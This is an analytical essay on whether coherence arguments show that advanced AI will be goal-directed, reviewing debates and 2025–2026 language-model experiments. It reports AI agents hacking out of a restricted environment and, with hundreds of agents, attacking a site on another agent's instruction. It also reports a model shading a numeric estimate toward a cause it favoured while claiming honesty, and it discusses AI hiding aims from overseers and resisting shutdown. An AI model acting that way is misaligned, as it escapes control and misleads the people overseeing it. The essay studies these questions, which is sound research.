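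They agreed more about mathematics than about science. Yudkowsky thought someone could plausibly build a non-agentic superhuman theorem prover, perhaps by combining a huge store of shallow patterns with a separate search procedure. He worried more about science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments to tell them apart, and devising an experiment means choosing an action for its effects.

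Ngo's main evidence was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do many reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky attributed its performance to memorised shallow patterns and doubted that larger versions alone would lead to general intelligence. Ngo also said he would have been less optimistic if language models had needed reinforcement learning on complex tasks before they could learn to reason, but GPT-3 could do some reasoning without it. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so GPT-3 is a weaker guide to current models than it was to the models of 2021.

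Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will be capable enough to help solve the safety problem before it becomes strongly consequentialist. Soares, who moderated, suggested that Ngo's hopes rest on there being a period when this is true. Yudkowsky did not expect such a period, though he said his model allowed it. He expected that the first systems able to do tasks such as making two strawberries identical down to their cells would be dangerous. He thought this task would require inventing a new branch of engineering. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo gave a reason to expect fewer sudden jumps in capability. Chimpanzees evolved without a culture that accumulates knowledge, so evolution was not selecting them for technology, and humans gained a great deal once they had such a culture. AIs learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo argued that later systems won't get a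 large boost from acquiring it.

### How much confidence the theory deserves

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how far to trust the theory behind these claims. Ngo cited Yudkowsky's earlier writing on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. Deep learning has since produced powerful systems without it. Ngo suspected that consequentialism might likewise be a sound idea that other developments make less relevant. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments had not been wrong about self-improvement, but that other things had happened first. Ngo pointed out that a forecast of disaster then also needs the premise that nothing else will happen first this time, and Yudkowsky agreed.

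Ngo asked for successful predictions made using expected utility theory. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence for the theory. Natural selection trained humans to get by on the savanna, yet they went to the moon. He thinks the ability carried over because the coherence in human behaviour is simple, even though the brain is complex. He said the theory's other predictions are true but too familiar to impress anyone. For example, it predicts that people want some things more than others, act on what they think is likely, and look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks one. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which gets no credit for predicting that people will enjoy sex because everyone already knew that.

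Ngo replied that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that predicting new data is the best protection against this. He thought that we should have learned something new from a theory as deep as Yudkowsky claimed about at least one of the only two known examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans. Yudkowsky said he would love to have such predictions. Without them, he was less confident in his theory than in thermodynamics, where he would tell someone that their perpetual motion machine can't work and end the discussion.

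I think Ngo's demand is reasonable, because the familiar facts don't distinguish between the rival views.

A person with a loose collection of habits and local aims would also want things, make plans and dodge regulations. The argument about AI depends on systems becoming more consistent across situations as they become more capable. Yudkowsky made one relevant forecast, that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will give weights to features of outcomes and to possible futures, and will divide limited resources between conflicting plans by roughly multiplying the two kinds of weight. A reader of the transcript suggested testing the theory on bacteria, which need energy, amino acids and membrane lipids. A bacterium that uses these coherently shouldn't burn energy turning one substance into another and back again. The reader did not know of any experiments that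 had checked such predictions.

### Grace's force towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) defends a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. She accepts that an observer can describe any behaviour as maximizing some utility function. But a system also has internal states that produce its behaviour, and those may conflict. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

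Her example of a conflicted AI is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor may replace it.

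Grace also argues that such changes tend to make a system more goal-directed. Suppose a system will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. Once it becomes consistent, it is more likely to settle on trading twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to start twitching in one exact sequence. It will want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it.

Grace does not claim that this proves advanced AI will be goal-directed. Nobody knows how strong the force towards coherence is, and it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as their choices in the Allais paradox show. It also has no obvious effect on a system without anything like preferences. AI Impacts likewise concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in a system that is already slightly goal-directed. Even then, Grace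 is unsure whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become more coherent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it can find a preference in favour of almost any change, including one that makes it less coherent.

Ngo replied to Grace that the argument still lacks an account of what preferences are. In her notes, Grace suggests that an internal state might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But that is close to the usual meaning of "goal-directed", so the argument assumes a little of the goal-directedness it is meant to explain. It can explain why weak goals might become stronger, but not where the first ones come from.

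### Training as a source of goals

In a 2026 comment on Shah's 2018 post, Yudkowsky said that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalise an AI for going in circles. An AI that keeps paying to swap apples, bananas and cherries ends up with less and scores worse, so training weakens whatever led it to make those trades. Natural selection likewise weakens tendencies that make animals waste energy. An AI could in principle have an infinitely strong preference for a history full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference too.

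Yudkowsky cited as an example the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI systems hacked their way out of a restricted environment. He argued that systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this. The incident is good evidence that trained systems can pursue an outcome effectively despite obstacles, but weaker evidence that they pursue the same outcomes from one task to the next, as an agent with a single utility function would.

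One reply divided the case into two claims. The first is that the AI will care about outcomes. The second is that a highly competent AI that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist shutdown. The commenter thought training on outcomes, which developers already do, was a perfectly good reason to believe the first claim. But the theorems don't establish it, since an AI could just as competently satisfy a desire to act at random. The commenter expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought the lack of a proof left room for exceptions, which matters for making AI safe.

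The division is right, and Yudkowsky's reply depends on what developers grade, because training removes a preference only if acting on it lowers the score. If developers grade a delivery robot on parcels delivered, training will discourage long detours but won't remove a preference between two equally fast routes. If they also grade how the robot drives, it may develop preferences about its driving as well as about the parcels. Training also doesn't necessarily produce a desire for the thing it grades. Yudkowsky had made this point to Ngo in 2021, when he said that hard optimization produces things that correlate with the target in training, and not the target itself. So his argument gives a reason to expect some outcome-directed goals, but not a way to predict which ones.

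The commenters then disagreed about whether all this counts as a coherence argument. One side reserved the term for the claim that agents which steer effectively towards outcomes will act like utility maximizers. They thought the claim that developers will keep training AI on the outcomes of long tasks belonged to a different kind of argument, because it is a forecast about people. The other side said the term had always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's, and that anyone who wanted to narrow it should propose another name for the whole group. They thought Shah's post made a correct, narrower point but had a title that misled people. Both sides accepted that training on outcomes can make an AI goal-directed, so they were fairly close on the substance.

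They disagreed most sharply about a pretend stock market in a school, where the students don't care about finishing with lots of fake money and instead want the prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 69 or 666. The commenter who had divided the case in two said that this market would be full of obvious chances for riskless profit, because nobody wants the money. Someone on the other side answered that the jokers would soon run out of money, and students who traded more consistently would then set the prices. On this view, markets push towards coherence even if no participant is interested in it.

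The answer works because students who happen to gain money have more influence over later prices, whatever their goals. If the teacher topped up every account each morning, the jokers would never run out of money, and the funny prices could last all term. In AI training, the score has the same role as the money, and developers decide what raises it.

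## Whether trained systems fit the model, and whether safety needs agent theory

Since 2025, researchers have run language-model experiments that bear on the coherence argument. Most measure something narrower than goal-directedness, such as whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, whether its mistakes follow a pattern, or how hard it works at a task.

### Consistent choices between outcomes

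Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed them in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models and asked which of the two each model would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". By repeating each question with the options in both orders, the researchers estimated how often a model picks one outcome over the other. They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility *m*<sub>x</sub> and a variance *v*<sub>x</sub>, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

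$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the parrot's average utility is one unit above that of a rival outcome, and each variance is one half, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

Such a function predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one in the fruit example. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility a model gave a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as with the winner of a future election. The models' makers had not set out to build expected utility maximizers, so these results are evidence that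 training can produce preferences of roughly that form.

The evidence for completeness is weaker. The paper treats a model's growing decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but a forced choice between "A" and "B" leaves no way to record a lack of preference. A preferential gap of the kind Thornley describes would look like noise or indifference.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, showed that the preferences a model states can depend on the answer format. Mazeika and colleagues had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same 11 countries. When they gave it a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. They concluded that such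 answers largely depend on how the question is asked.

That conclusion may go too far. GPT-4o may have learned in training to say that all lives count equally. If so, it would take the neutral option whenever one is available, however it chooses when there isn't one. But a ranking that disappears when the model can decline to rank is poor evidence of a goal. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Mind the Gap* that a forced choice between two options reflects other things besides genuine preferences.

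### Consistent and random errors

If an advanced AI fails, it might be pursuing the wrong goal, or it might just be acting erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which is more common. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into a consistent part (bias) and a random part (variance). A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias, and one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. They define "error-incoherence" as

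$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on repairing software, and on questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimization algorithm step by step.

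In all these settings, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also prompt longer reasoning, the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments still don't settle the paper's conclusion. The confusion may come first and cause the model to reason for longer.

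The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. In the imitation experiment, larger networks learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of advanced AI will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

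In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM replies that larger models were more coherent in most settings, and that the measure gives little information about danger. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.03, while its successor has 0.0001 and 0.0009. Error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90% even though total error falls from 0.05 to 0.001. RobertM also notes that a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition.

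RobertM also complains that the paper largely assumes that AI won't deceive its overseers. An AI with a hidden aim would have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong, so these errors wouldn't reveal its aim. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that consistent errors would come to outnumber random ones if developers train an AI on a badly chosen objective, because a more capable model learns its objective better and pursues it less randomly. Step 4 of the coherence argument concerns such a case, where a powerful agent has a slightly wrong goal.

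They also give a theoretical reason for their prediction. Systems that optimize a fixed function are extremely rare among all systems that change over time, so they think making an AI behave like one should take considerable effort. But chess programs are also extremely rare among possible programs, and people build them by searching for them. As Yudkowsky argued in 2026, training on outcomes is a search of this kind.

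### Effort towards a given goal

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its abilities for the goal it has been given. Shah is one of the co-authors. Their score compares a model's actual result *R* with the result *R*<sub>0</sub> of acting at random and the result *R*\* that it would get by using its abilities fully:

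$$GD=\frac{E[R]-E[R_0]}{E[R^*]-E[R_0]}$$

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but its measurements of the blocks are noisy. The researchers first test how well it estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task. They then simulate how tall a tower it could build if it measured that well throughout. If random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and its actual towers average 17 cm, it scores two-thirds. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

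Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. All eight measured the blocks less often when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it measured each block only once and built a worse tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests the score reflects a fairly stable trait. But these models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies.

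A system can have consistent preferences, consistent errors or persistence without the other two. A program that answers questionnaires from a fixed list has consistent preferences, even if it never acts on them. A calculator with a stuck key makes consistent errors but has no goals. A contractor may work tirelessly on whatever the client orders and have no stake in the result. Step 4 requires an AI that adjusts its actions to bring about an outcome, and an AI with a lasting goal of its own would do this without being asked. Persistence is the closest to this of the three because it concerns action, but Everitt and colleagues measured it only for goals stated in the prompt. A better test is whether a model acts differently when its actions affect something it has stated a preference for.

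### Whether preferences guide action

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran such a test on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the method from *Utility Engineering*, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then gave each model several writing tasks. In one task, the model entered an essay competition and was told that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking. The other tasks were grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. A panel of three language models compared each pair of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

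The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better work than no prize. Yet the models could write better, since texts written under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The prize did affect their work when winning would fund something plainly harmful, such as research on bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups. Those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written for no stated prize.

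In *do llms have desires*, a discussion of the study, someone objected that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply was that the models' written reasoning rarely showed this suspicion. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found by forced choice are not desires that motivate a model, so disturbing preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. They did not test the most advanced models of the time.

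Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, did test several leading models and got different results. In one task, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentions a bet that will send money to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeds a threshold. In one run, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 answered 40 million or less. A summary of the model's reasoning shows its estimate falling from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while it kept insisting that it was being honest. This looks like the kind of search that Yudkowsky described.

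Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two outings for a group of friends. The models tended to choose whichever they had rated higher in a separate conversation. Most still did so when they could use a clock as a source of random digits. That they reached the same result by a new method is a small sign that they cared about the outcome. But the bias disappeared when they had a coin-flipping tool, so the preference was too weak to make them override an explicit random result. Some of the bias may also come from concern for the users, because the models mostly preferred the activities they thought best for the people asking.

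In an exploratory experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to send money with a tool that always failed. All three tried more times for some recipients than for others. When Gemini could choose the recipient, it kept trying until the 300-turn limit in 68% of runs.

These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because shading an estimate or retrying a payment is easier than writing a better essay, and the two studies used different models. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences affected their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

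So some preferences do guide action, but there is less evidence that they stay the same from one setting to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers on standard tests of preference with their play in strategic games. The models appeared more concerned about the other player's payoff and the environment in the tests than in the games. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* notes that one model can adopt personas with radically different preferences, and identifies an internal signal that tracks these preferences as they change with the prompt. If that is typical, a model may keep the same internal mechanism for representing preferences while the preferences themselves change.

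Tests of behaviour can also miss a wrong objective. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with such an objective may still behave well because good behaviour is useful to it, so task success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable.

### Whether safety needs a theory of agents

Step 5 is the claim that making advanced AI safe requires a theory of ideal agents. The dispute over it involves three separate questions: whether AI will be an agent, whether utility theory describes trained agents with limited computing power, and whether the theory would help even if it describes them badly.

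AI systems are already agents in the everyday sense. Levine reports that as of May 2026 they succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take skilled people about sixteen hours, up from tasks that take seconds in 2019. In the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, hundreds of AI agents took on the goal of hacking the site after another AI agent gave it to them. Systems can therefore pursue a goal together that none of them started with. This makes agency a practical concern even if no model has a fixed utility function.

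It is more doubtful whether utility theory describes such systems. Levine calls the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback. The ideal agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, then searches an exponentially large number of possible futures for the best policy. Ten available actions at each of twenty steps already give 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. Since training doesn't reliably give an agent the goal it was graded on, Levine thinks a theory predicting an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

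Economists have developed theories of bounded rationality to deal with limited computation. Levine gives more space to an approach from neuroscience called active inference, in which an agent settles for approximate beliefs that are cheaper to compute. Its goal is a probability distribution *g* over the observations it would like to receive. An animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds the cold "surprising" and looks for warmth. For a sequence of observations *x*<sub>t</sub>, we can translate this goal into a utility function:

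$$u=\sum_t \log g(x_t)$$

The agent also values information for its own sake, whereas an ideal utility maximizer values information only for what it helps achieve. So this rival theory gives a different account of how an agent plans and forms beliefs, but it still assumes that the agent has a goal from the start. Like the VNM theorem, it doesn't explain where goals come from.

Some people defend agent theory even if it describes real systems badly. A reviewer of Shah's 2018 post argued that studying strongly goal-directed agents, as the simple case, can help researchers understand less goal-directed ones. Physicists often start with motion without friction and add friction later, which works because they know how friction changes the result. Nobody yet has a comparable correction for a model that acts on a preference in one setting but not in another.

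In a stylized dialogue about markets, Wentworth complains that alignment researchers lack even the basic theory of agents. A market can avoid giving money away for nothing even though no single utility function describes it, which makes it a simple counterexample to the assumption that every unexploitable system has a utility function. Wentworth later argued, with Lorell, that such a market has a reason to complete its preferences, meaning to rank options it had left unranked. Whether or not the later argument is right, this is a case where theory turned a vague worry about agents into a claim precise enough to refute.

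Shah doubts that there is a single algorithm for planning. If one system plans by searching through possibilities and another relies on thousands of learned shortcuts, we may learn little about either from knowing how an ideal planner works. A commenter went further in October 2025, in response to a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction), arguing that it is a mistake to treat the theory's formalism as a description of how intelligence works.

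Both objections are strongest against claims about what happens inside an AI, and weaker against theorems about anything that performs well, however it does so. Levine describes one such theorem, by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. It shows that if an agent makes good decisions across many altered versions of its environment, an observer who knows the agent's utility function can work out what its behaviour implies about cause and effect.

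For example, suppose an agent chooses between two treatments and wants only to cure patients. Treatment A always works on one variant of a disease and never on the other, while B works equally well on both, though we don't know how well. We vary the share of patients with the first variant and watch which treatment the agent chooses. If it switches from B to A when that share reaches 60%, it is acting as if B cures 60% of patients. The theorem extends this method to much more complicated environments and to imperfect agents. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the causal model we recover is slightly less accurate. A later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel covers agents that pursue multi-step goals, and applies even to agents that usually fail.

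This is probably the best kind of case for agent theory, because we learn something useful about imperfect systems without assuming how they think. But we have to start from a known utility function, and for safety that is often what we most want to find out. If the agent also cares about side effects, switching at 60% might mean it expects B to cure only half of patients but likes B's milder side effects. Levine points out that without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals.
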